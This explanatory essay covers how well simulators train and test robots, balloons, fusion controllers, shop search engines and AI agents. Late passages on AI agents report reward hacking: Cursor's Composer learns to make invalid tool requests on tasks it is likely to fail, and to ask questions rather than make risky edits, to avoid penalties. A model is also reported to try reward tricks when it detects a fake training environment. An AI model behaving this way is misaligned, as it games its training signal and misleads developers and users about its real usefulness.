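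Running more simulations helps only if the simulator can produce the failure. A video model that turns failed grasps into successes will hide some of the failures that engineers are looking for. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tried to correct this problem, but found no statistically established improvement in task success when a robot chose its actions with the corrected model. Simulators are more useful for finding failures than for showing that there are none. The Google DeepMind team generated scenes with hazards such as sharp objects, watched for unsafe behaviour, and reproduced examples on the real robot.

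A simulator that predicts well in one test may also fail to do so under new conditions. Both π0 tests used the same robot, policy and simulator, yet removing one starting position eliminated the correlation. SIMPLER's tests used mostly rigid objects, so they provide little evidence about cloth or liquids.

New policies pose a similar problem, especially if they train in the simulator. The policies in SIMPLER learned from real demonstrations, so they couldn't learn to exploit the simulator's errors, but a policy that trains in the simulator could, for example by sliding along walls. Engineers who use a simulator for both training and testing therefore need new paired trials after each substantial round of training, because the earlier trials tested the policy before it had learned such a trick.

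## When has the simulator been enough for robots, and when has it not?

Some simulator-trained policies have worked on real robots with no further training. Others looked just as good in simulation but failed most of their real trials. Much of the difference comes from the task, because simulators model some tasks better than others, and some tasks let a robot correct more error as it goes.

### Walking

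Walking has the strongest record of zero-shot transfer, which means running a simulator-trained policy in the real world with no further learning. In 2025, the robotics company Figure used simulation to teach a humanoid to walk (Lee, 2026, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*). Figure said a few hours of simulation supplied years' worth of practice, and that the real robot then walked "with no tweaks or changes". Four-legged robots have coped with much rougher ground. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki et al., 2022) reports that a robot with a simulator-trained controller completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human hikers.

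Simulators have been enough for basic walking partly because there is relatively little to get wrong. Almost everything that moves is part of the robot, and engineers can measure the lengths and masses of its stiff limbs once. The ground is less predictable, but it usually stays still. A basic walking policy also doesn't need a camera. It can use joint angles and readings from an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration, and both are much easier to simulate than images.

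Domain randomization suits walking because one cautious gait can work on many surfaces. When a single gait isn't enough, the policy can estimate the current physics from the robot's recent movements, as in Rapid Motor Adaptation.

Feedback compensates for many of the remaining errors. Suppose each step pushes a robot 1 centimetre off course in a way the simulator didn't predict. Without feedback, the robot is 50 centimetres off after 50 steps. If the policy removes half of the accumulated error at every step, the robot never drifts more than 2 centimetres, which hardly matters for walking across a room.

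Training only in a simulator is not enough when the ground behaves unlike anything in the simulator, or when one error can cause a fall. The four-legged robot that Levy and colleagues tested mostly failed on a slippery slope and on memory foam until it trained on real data. In TWIML AI's podcast episode *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), Nikita Rudin of Flexion Robotics argues that walking is still far from solved. Rudin also says that visual inputs add noise and make transfer much harder, which matters for any robot that has to see a step before reaching it.

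### Agile humanoid motion

Jumps, kicks and fast turns leave a robot less time to correct errors. In mid-air it can't push against the ground, so it can't correct a take-off error until it lands.

Humanoids usually learn such motions by imitating people. Shi's *From Sim2Real 1.0 to 4.0 for Humanoid Whole Body Control* describes one system that starts with more than 10,000 recorded human motions and fits them to the robot's proportions. A policy with access to the simulated robot's full state tries to follow them all, to identify those the robot can't physically perform. The researchers remove those motions, then train a second policy that uses only information available on the real robot.

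He, Gao and colleagues (2025) added a correction from real data in *ASAP*. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation to follow a human motion, run it on the real robot, and record the commands and the resulting movement.
2. Replay the recorded commands in the simulator, where the robot moves somewhat differently. Train a second network to adjust each command so that the simulated robot reproduces the real movement.
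3. Build this network into the simulator and continue training the policy there.
4. Run the policy on the real robot without the second network.

The correction is left out at the end because its purpose is to make the simulator as imperfect as the robot. If a real ankle turns only 80% as far as commanded, the network learns to shrink a 10-degree command to 8 degrees in simulation. The policy then learns to command 12.5 degrees to get a 10-degree turn, and the real ankle turns by 10 degrees.

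The correction adds a discrepancy term to the action instead of the predicted state. It can represent a weak motor well, because a smaller command has the same effect, but not an error that no change of command would reproduce, such as a foot that sticks to the floor. It also needs real recordings of strenuous motions, which are hard on the hardware. On the real humanoid, He et al. corrected only the four ankle joints, because correcting all 23 joints would have taken more data than they could collect.

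### Drone racing

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) used less than a minute of additional real flight to prepare their drone system, Swift, to race three human champions. Swift had to fly three laps of a 75-metre course through seven square gates, using only its onboard camera and sensors. The pilots had practised on the course for a week and flew drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's.

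| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, by half a second. It lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. If Swift and the champions were equally good, Swift would have a record at least this good about 21% of the time, so the races show that it was at the champions' level, but not that it was better.

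Training began with 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Kaufmann and colleagues then corrected the simulator with real flight data rather than randomizing the drone's dynamics. They flew the first policy on the real course for about 50 seconds, while an external motion-capture system tracked the drone's true position. They compared these flights with the simulator and with the onboard sensors to derive two corrections. The first predicts the extra acceleration that the simulator misses, by averaging its values at the five most similar moments in the recorded flights. The second uses Gaussian processes to model how the drone's estimate of its own position and motion drifts. They added both to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

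The missing accelerations were largely repeatable, so a single best estimate was enough to correct them. But the drift varied from flight to flight, so the policy trained on many random versions of it. This is domain randomization with a range taken from data, which is narrower and more realistic than a range set by hand.

To test how much the corrections helped, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives: a policy trained in an idealized simulator, the same kind of policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller following a precomputed route. All of them completed the course under idealized conditions. When they added either realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, none of the three alternatives finished a single lap, while Swift still completed the course with slightly slower laps.

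This comparison took place in simulation. It also favoured Swift, because the sensor errors in the test came from the same model that Swift had trained on. Kaufmann and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the alternatives that model too. The alternatives all improved, but only Swift reliably finished.

The drifting position estimate was probably a bigger obstacle to flying without outside help than the error in the simulated physics. The first policy, trained without either correction, could already race the real drone around the course when motion capture supplied its exact position, so the simulated physics was good enough to fly on.

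Fifty seconds was enough partly because the simulator was already very detailed. Kaufmann and colleagues had fitted its aerodynamics to real flights on the course and included the battery's falling voltage. The task was also narrow, since the corrections only had to be right for one drone on one course, near the path it would fly. A second round of real data and training changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds. But the system relies on the course looking as it did during training, so a change in lighting can make it fail, and it never learned to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could handle both.

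### Manipulation from camera images

Robot arms have a more mixed record. Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing policy succeeded in 89% of real trials, but policies transferred directly from simulation did poorly on all five tasks that Yin and colleagues tried.

A robot arm has to handle objects whose weight, shape and friction may be unknown, and it usually has to find them with a camera. The task often leaves little room for error. In one common test, a peg has to enter a hole with 2 millimetres of clearance, so the 2-centimetre drift that was harmless in walking would be ten times too large.

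A standard way to train a robot arm to act from camera images uses a teacher and a student. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning with the exact positions of all objects, and the student learns to copy the teacher's actions from images. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) instead trained the camera-based policy directly with reinforcement learning. Their method, DRIFT, gets its visual features from a frozen network pretrained on a large collection of natural images. The table compares DRIFT on a real Franka arm with two versions of the teacher-student method, one that also freezes the image network and one that continues to train it.

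| Task | Method | Success in simulation | Real success | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | DRIFT | 99.7% | 100% | 20 |
| Lift a cube | Student, frozen | 96.4% | 100% | 20 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | DRIFT | 99.3% | 76.7% | 30 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | Student, frozen | 93.6% | 30.0% | 30 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | Student, learning | 92.1% | 16.7% | 30 |
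| Insert a peg | DRIFT | 82.3% | 66.7% | 30 |
| Insert a peg | Student, frozen | 78.5% | 23.3% | 30 |
| Insert a peg | Student, learning | 74.6% | 6.7% | 30 |

Lifting a cube transfers perfectly, but the two tasks that need sustained or precise contact do not. On both of those tasks, the simulator ranks the methods correctly but greatly understates the differences between the methods. For peg insertion, its prediction was 16 points too high for DRIFT and 68 points too high for the student with the learning image network. By the rule $n_0 = s^2/b^2$, the first prediction is worth about 10 real trials and the second less than one, so how much weight to give the same simulator can depend heavily on the policy.

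The choice of image network had an even larger effect. When either of two other networks replaced the one in DRIFT, peg insertion still succeeded about 73% of the time in simulation, but only 3% and 10% of the time on the real arm. The simulated physics was the same in each case, so the failures on the real arm probably came from how the networks responded to real images.

Marangola and colleagues looked for a warning sign in simulation by testing policies under conditions outside their training range, such as heavier objects, shifted cameras and sudden pushes. The student method lost about 42% of its success rate, compared with 14% for DRIFT. This left DRIFT 61% ahead, which they compare with its 59% lead on the real robot. These figures are misleadingly close, because the real average includes the cube, on which both methods scored 100%, while the simulated tests left it out. On the other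 two tasks, DRIFT's real success rate was about 2.7 times the student's. The simulated tests therefore ranked the two methods correctly but underestimated DRIFT's advantage.

The researchers did not train these policies on real data, but they used it to calibrate the simulated camera and to fit the simulated joints to recordings of the real arm. They also ran five real trials of each of three trained policies to decide which one to evaluate fully. With 30 trials, a measured success rate of 67% is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 83%. Even at 83%, the arm would fail on about one peg in six.

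### Rebuilding a real scene in simulation

Another approach is to give up on a simulator for every kitchen and build one for a particular kitchen. Researchers call this real-to-sim-to-real. Li, Torne and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Reality through Simulation*, developed a system called RialTo that works as follows:

1. A user scans the scene with a phone app or a similar tool, separates the objects on a screen, and marks moving parts such as drawer hinges. Six people without expertise each managed this in under 15 minutes of active work.
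2. A person demonstrates the task about 15 times on the real robot, and a policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.
3. That policy attempts the task in the rebuilt scene. Its successes become simulated demonstrations that include the exact position of every object.
4. Reinforcement learning improves on these demonstrations in simulation while the program moves objects around and adds disturbances. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the demonstrations.
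5. A camera-based policy learns to copy the result, using both simulated data and the original real demonstrations.

RialTo improved the average success rate by 67% over the baselines across eight tasks, including stacking dishes in a rack and putting books on a shelf. The tests varied the objects' positions, added clutter and disturbed the robot as it worked.

Scanning corrects the shape and layout of the scene but not its physics. RialTo gives every object the same default mass and friction, which are usually wrong. The demonstrations compensate for this because a policy that must stay close to what worked on the real robot has less freedom to exploit a false friction value. They act as a second prior, from the real world, but the robot may also miss a better method that nobody demonstrated.

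World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presents a commercial version that is also meant to match the dynamics. World Labs checks each rebuilt scene by running the same commands in simulation and on the real robot. Policies trained entirely in these simulators ran for an hour without human help on each of five tasks, including routing a power cord around a refrigerator, plugging in cables and moving test tubes. The cable results are notable because simulators have long been bad at modeling how cables bend. World Labs gives no success rates for these policies. If one attempt takes a minute, an hour without failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

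In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask whether a policy can learn better inside a video world model than from demonstrations or in a conventional simulator. Using a video world model avoids building a scene by hand.

### Simulation first or real data first?

Robotics companies and researchers disagree about which of these approaches deserves the most effort. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to develop as language models did, first learning by imitation and then improving through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Robots trained by imitation still make too many mistakes, and it isn't practical for people to correct them by hand on every new task. Reinforcement learning could remove those mistakes, and Vedder is highly confident that the winning method will be to run it in conventional simulators, using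 environments rebuilt from real scenes. Vedder still wants robots to begin by imitating real data, so the disagreement is mostly about how to train them after that.

World Labs makes a similar case and adds that simulators are useful for testing. On a task in which two robot arms pass a cube between them, it ran 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones for each policy version. The simulator ranked the policies correctly, and its regions of success and failure were similar to those in the real trials. World Labs argues that a simulator doesn't have to match real success rates as long as it leads engineers to the same decisions. That is reasonable for choosing between two policies, but not for deciding whether a policy is reliable enough to use.

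The robotics company Generalist has the most striking evidence for starting with real data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation. The company found that the error $L$ in predicting the next action on a new task falls with the amount of earlier training data $D$ according to a power law:

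$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Success rates on real robots rose with more data too. A power law makes progress predictable but not necessarily cheap. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data.

By April 2026, Generalist had collected more than half a million hours of data for its next model, GEN-1. The initial training data came from people wearing recording devices as they worked, without robots or simulation. The model then learned each task from about an hour of robot data.

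| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention. Its success rates are well above those DRIFT reached on block pushing and peg insertion, but GEN-1 was tested on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that real data would beat simulation on the same task. GEN-1 had better algorithms than GEN-0 as well as more data, so data alone may not explain its lead. Generalist says that some tasks it has tried do not reach 99% success.

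Others emphasize learning after deployment. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, argues that getting a model to succeed some of the time is fairly easy but making it reliable is hard, and that the remedy is to train it on the mistakes it makes in the real world. In November 2025, the company introduced π*0.6, which uses reinforcement learning to raise success rates and speed on real tasks. Its co-founder Sergey Levine told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that once robots are useful enough to deploy, they can collect the experience that improves them. Nomagic (2026), which makes warehouse robots, expects simulation to become a complement to this kind of learning rather than a primary source of data. All these companies have a commercial interest in the approach they recommend, as World Labs does in simulation.

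The simulation and real-data approaches overlap. World Labs uses real recordings to build its simulators, and RialTo needs real demonstrations. The technology site tbreak reports that Generalist's later model, GEN-1.5, can take a demonstration recorded in simulation as its instruction for a real task, even though its earlier training included no simulated data. It is still unclear whether an hour of work on a new task is better spent scanning the scene or operating the robot, because no one has published a comparison using the same robot, task and budget.

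Whether a simulator is enough may depend on how many robots are available. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time needs about 100,000 attempts to produce 1,000 failures to learn from. At a minute each, that takes 69 days with one robot but 17 hours with a fleet of 100. A laboratory with one arm can hardly improve such a policy without a simulator, even if some of the simulated failures would not happen in reality. A company with thousands of robots at work can collect real failures every day, as long as its customers can tolerate them.

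## Does the same hold outside robotics?

Researchers have also used simulators to train controllers for high-altitude balloons, fusion plasmas and online shops' search engines, all of which are hard to practise on directly. A balloon can stay up for hundreds of days, a plasma can go out of control in milliseconds, and a shop loses sales when its search engine shows customers the wrong goods. The balloon and the plasma resemble the best cases in robotics. The shop is harder because its simulator has to predict how people behave, and the same problem affects AI agents that work with users.

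### Balloons in uncertain winds

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons at an altitude of about 20 kilometres to provide internet access until it closed in 2021. Each balloon had to stay within 50 kilometres of a chosen point, but it could steer only by rising or sinking to a wind that blew the right way. It measured the wind only where it flew and relied on forecasts, which were sometimes wrong, for the wind everywhere else.

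Bellemare and colleagues, in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020), treated this uncertainty as part of the task. They added random variation to records of past winds, so each simulated flight had plausible but unfamiliar conditions. During a flight, a Gaussian process corrected the forecast using the balloon's measurements. The controller received the remaining uncertainty as an input, so it could learn to rely less on uncertain wind estimates.

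Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives Loon's account of the results. The controller trained for a few weeks on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In July 2019, Loon flew it over Peru alongside a balloon that used StationSeeker, a conventional controller that engineers had refined for years. The learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout. A longer test over the Pacific lasted 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, in a region where StationSeeker was known to work very well. The learned controller kept its balloons in range more often and used less power, and Loon then adopted it for normal operations.

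The simulator only needed to produce a realistic range of winds, not predict the wind on a particular day, because the controller could respond to new measurements during the flight. A balloon drifting at 5 metres per second takes nearly three hours to travel 50 kilometres, which leaves time for many corrections. However, the tests don't show that reinforcement learning was necessary. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that researchers have rarely compared reinforcement learning with other methods, and describes planning with an explicit model as promising but underexplored.

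### Keeping a fusion plasma in shape

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a hot plasma away from the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control all 19 magnetic coils of a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network reads about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the coil voltages 10,000 times a second. Control must be this fast because tall, narrow plasmas are unstable. In the most unstable plasma they report, an uncorrected vertical drift would grow almost threefold in 0.7 milliseconds, which leaves time for only seven commands.

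Their simulator calculates how magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure, but not how heat moves through the plasma. A few adjustable parameters represent the missing physics, and Degrave and colleagues applied domain randomization to them, using ranges based on earlier experiments. The simulator also included delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets measured on the real machine. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

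The controller then ran on the tokamak with no further learning. In the basic test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current, against a tolerance of 5, and 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's shape, against a tolerance of 2. The method for reconstructing the shape is accurate only to about a centimetre, so the true shape error may differ from this figure. Other controllers produced several advanced shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the chamber for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

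Degrave and colleagues knew that the simulator was unreliable in some conditions, so they trained the controller to avoid them. If a simulated plasma entered those conditions, the controller received a penalty or the attempt ended. They used the same technique for a fault in the real power supplies, which can leave a coil's current stuck at zero as it changes direction if the commanded voltage is too low. A penalty on currents near zero taught the controller to raise the voltage as the current reversed, so the current passed through zero quickly.

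This handles structural error with little effort, since it requires neither a better simulator nor a discrepancy term. But it only works for errors that engineers already know about, and it can rule out good solutions in the forbidden regions.

Fine-tuning on real data was possible in principle, but Degrave and colleagues doubted that records of past experiments were varied enough. For a new plasma shape, there might be no records at all. Collecting them would require a controller that could already produce the shape, and that controller would have to be trained in the simulator.

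### Simulated customers

The physics of winds and plasmas stays the same whatever a controller does, but customers' habits can change in response to a shop. Customers also have no equations of motion, so Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, learned a simulator from about 400 million records of searches on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. They collected these records while ranking results for some real customers with randomly chosen settings, which gave the simulator examples of how people respond to many different rankings.

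One network generates customers and their search requests, with extra terms in its training that keep the mix of customer types realistic. A second imitates customers' decisions to buy something, turn the page or leave. It trains against a third network, which is trained to distinguish simulated behaviour from real behaviour. Shi and colleagues train an imitation of the search engine at the same time, so that the simulated customers learn to respond to changing search results.

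A search policy trained in this simulator could do well there but badly with real customers. Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulator was most accurate for actions like those in the records, which were mostly vectors $a$ of small size $\|a\|$. They reduced the reward $r$ for larger ones:

$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1 + \rho\,\max\{\|a\| - \mu,\,0\}}$$

With $\rho = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, an action of size 0.51 earns two thirds of its normal reward. On the real site, the policy trained with this penalty always produced more sales than the one trained without it.

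In the main live test, customers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages chosen by the simulator-trained policy, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies that learned directly from the same records. The simulator-trained policy also brought in over 2% more revenue. This is good evidence that training in the simulator worked better than learning directly from the records, though neither comparison was with Taobao's usual search engine.

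The advantage may not last. Shi and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's data, then tested it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. The policy's advantage over random settings shrank with time. When they built the training simulator by copying customers' recorded choices, the resulting policy was worse than random after a month. A simulator of customers therefore needs regular new data, even if it was accurate at first.

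It also leaves out long-term reactions. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that the policy's actions don't affect what the simulated user does in the next round. Such a simulator would not penalize a policy that annoys people until they stop visiting. The purchase rate in a short live test could miss the same problem, because it only counts people who still visit.

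### Simulated users for AI agents

Developers often train or test AI agents built on language models by having another language model play the user. In τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, the simulated user follows written instructions, for example to return an order. The agent talks to this user and operates the company's software, and a program checks whether the final database is correct. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce.

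Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated user with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and 77.8% with the most generous simulated user. That 14-point error gives this simulator an effective prior size of only about 11 real conversations.

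The simulated users were too cooperative. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated users also tended to give all the necessary details at once and complain less when something went wrong. An agent trained with them would get little practice at asking for a missing order number or calming an angry customer.

Making a simulated user more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to match their findings about real people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its predictions of the agent's success became less accurate. Four models trained to imitate people or their conversations also failed to close the gap between simulated and real users.

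Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an accurate average can hide large errors. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the average error across the six levels was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

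Chance explains some of this, because Seshadri and colleagues measured each task's simulated success from only five runs. A task with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five about 17% of the time. Chance can't explain the differences between groups of people as easily, since all of them worked from the same pool of tasks. For speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time and the simulator's average error was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the error was 20.3 points. A simulated user that is a reasonable prior for one group can therefore be a poor one for another.

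The same agent's success rate also varied from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which language model played the user. A simulated user may share the agent's biases, especially if both are the same model. They might interpret a vague request the same way, so the test would miss a misunderstanding that would occur with a person. When GPT-4o played both parts, the results varied less between runs than with any other simulated user. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that similarity between the two models could be the reason, but three runs per model are too few to establish this.

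Simulators can also get the reward wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. GPT-5.1, acting as a simulated judge, rated the agent's conversation much more favourably than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. An agent trained on either signal could improve its score without becoming more useful to people.

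### Generated websites and households

Simulating software is easier, and the simulation may not have to be exact. DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, introduced, uses a language model to imitate the environment in which an agent works. It trains agents as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action, such as clicking a button on a shopping site.
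2. The simulating model looks up similar steps from past attempts, reasons about what the action would do, and writes a short description of the resulting page. It leaves out details such as the page's underlying code.
3. At the end of the attempt, the model decides whether the agent has completed the task, and the agent learns from this reward.
4. The model writes new versions of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, since these give it the most to learn.

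Chen and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning in the original environments. WebShop is an imitation shopping site, ALFWorld is a simulated household, and WebArena has realistic copies of several kinds of website. The table gives success rates averaged over three agent models and two training algorithms.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
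| Original environment only | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then original environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

On WebShop and ALFWorld, agents trained only in DreamGym did slightly worse than agents trained on 80,000 real steps. After further training on 5,000 real steps, or about 500 attempts, the DreamGym agents did better. This resembles fine-tuning a robot, where simulation provides most of the skill and a little real experience corrects it. On WebArena, the real steps made almost no difference, and the agents still failed about seven tasks out of eight.

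DreamGym still needs real data, despite the zero in the table, because the simulating model first learns from recorded attempts. A bigger limitation is that all three "real" environments are test environments, with stable layouts and no real customers. The results show that an agent can learn from an approximate copy of software, but they don't show how well it would then do on live websites.

A language model may also behave differently if it can tell that an environment is fake. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor, which makes a code editor, says this sometimes happens during training, and that the model then tries tricks that earn a higher reward in that environment. Cursor therefore makes its training environments resemble a user's computer as closely as possible.

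### Learning from live use

Cursor has so many users that it can also train directly on their reactions. Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If $p$ is the probability that the user accepts, a suggestion has an expected reward of

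$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Each round of training takes 1.5 to 2 hours, because Cursor has to release the updated model and collect new reactions to it. The version released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

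*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process at Cursor for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Composer first trains in simulated coding environments, which work well because a computer is easy to reproduce, but the person using it is much harder to simulate. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, and can release an updated model as often as every five hours.

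In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are modest gains for billions of tokens. They could mean that Composer had already learned most of what it needed in simulation, or that users' reactions are a noisy signal of what to change.

The reward can be wrong even when the users are real. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command that couldn't run. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a task has a 10% chance of success. Attempting it has an expected reward of −0.8, while making an invalid request has a reward of 0. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as failures. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because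 it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a related problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. Training to maximise the acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began to measure how much of the suggested code users kept.

User feedback can also be much harder to interpret than a robot's fall. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. Someone who spends 11 seconds checking a correct suggestion therefore gives it the same score as someone who dislikes it.

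Live training also exposes customers to a model's mistakes. Cursor runs automatic tests before each release. GitHub tries new models first on fixed test cases, then with its own and Microsoft's engineers, and finally on a small percentage of real requests. These checks limit the harm from a bad model, much as a robotics team might limit damage by first running a new policy at low speed.

### Does the gap explain uneven AI performance?

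Lee argues that the sim-to-real gap explains why AI has advanced much faster at some kinds of work than others. Go has exact rules, so a program can become superhuman by playing against itself. Programming languages also have exact rules, and the proof language Lean lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Skills learned in training therefore transfer well to real games, programs and proofs. Almost every other white-collar job involves dealing with people and the wider world, which are nearly impossible to simulate, so Lee doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions by 2027 or 2028.

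The studies of simulated users support part of this argument, because even the best current language models are poor substitutes for customers. The strongest objection is that a simulator can be useful without being accurate. Chen and colleagues argue that agents need varied and informative experience with believable consequences, not a perfect copy of reality. Once simulation has made an agent good enough to deploy, real users can provide the rest of its training, as they do at Cursor. Programming supports the objection, since coding agents have improved rapidly even though their users are hard to simulate.

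How far the objection applies to other professions depends on the feedback agents get there. Composer usually gets a response within an hour, and Cursor could complete about 1,750 rounds of training in a year by updating it every five hours. An agent could complete only two rounds a year if it took six months to find out whether a legal strategy or a building design had worked. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to slow even in programming as agents take on longer tasks, although each response should be more informative because the user will be judging a finished result. Lee's forecast therefore seems more likely to hold for law and architecture than for customer service, where an agent can often find out the same day whether it solved the problem.
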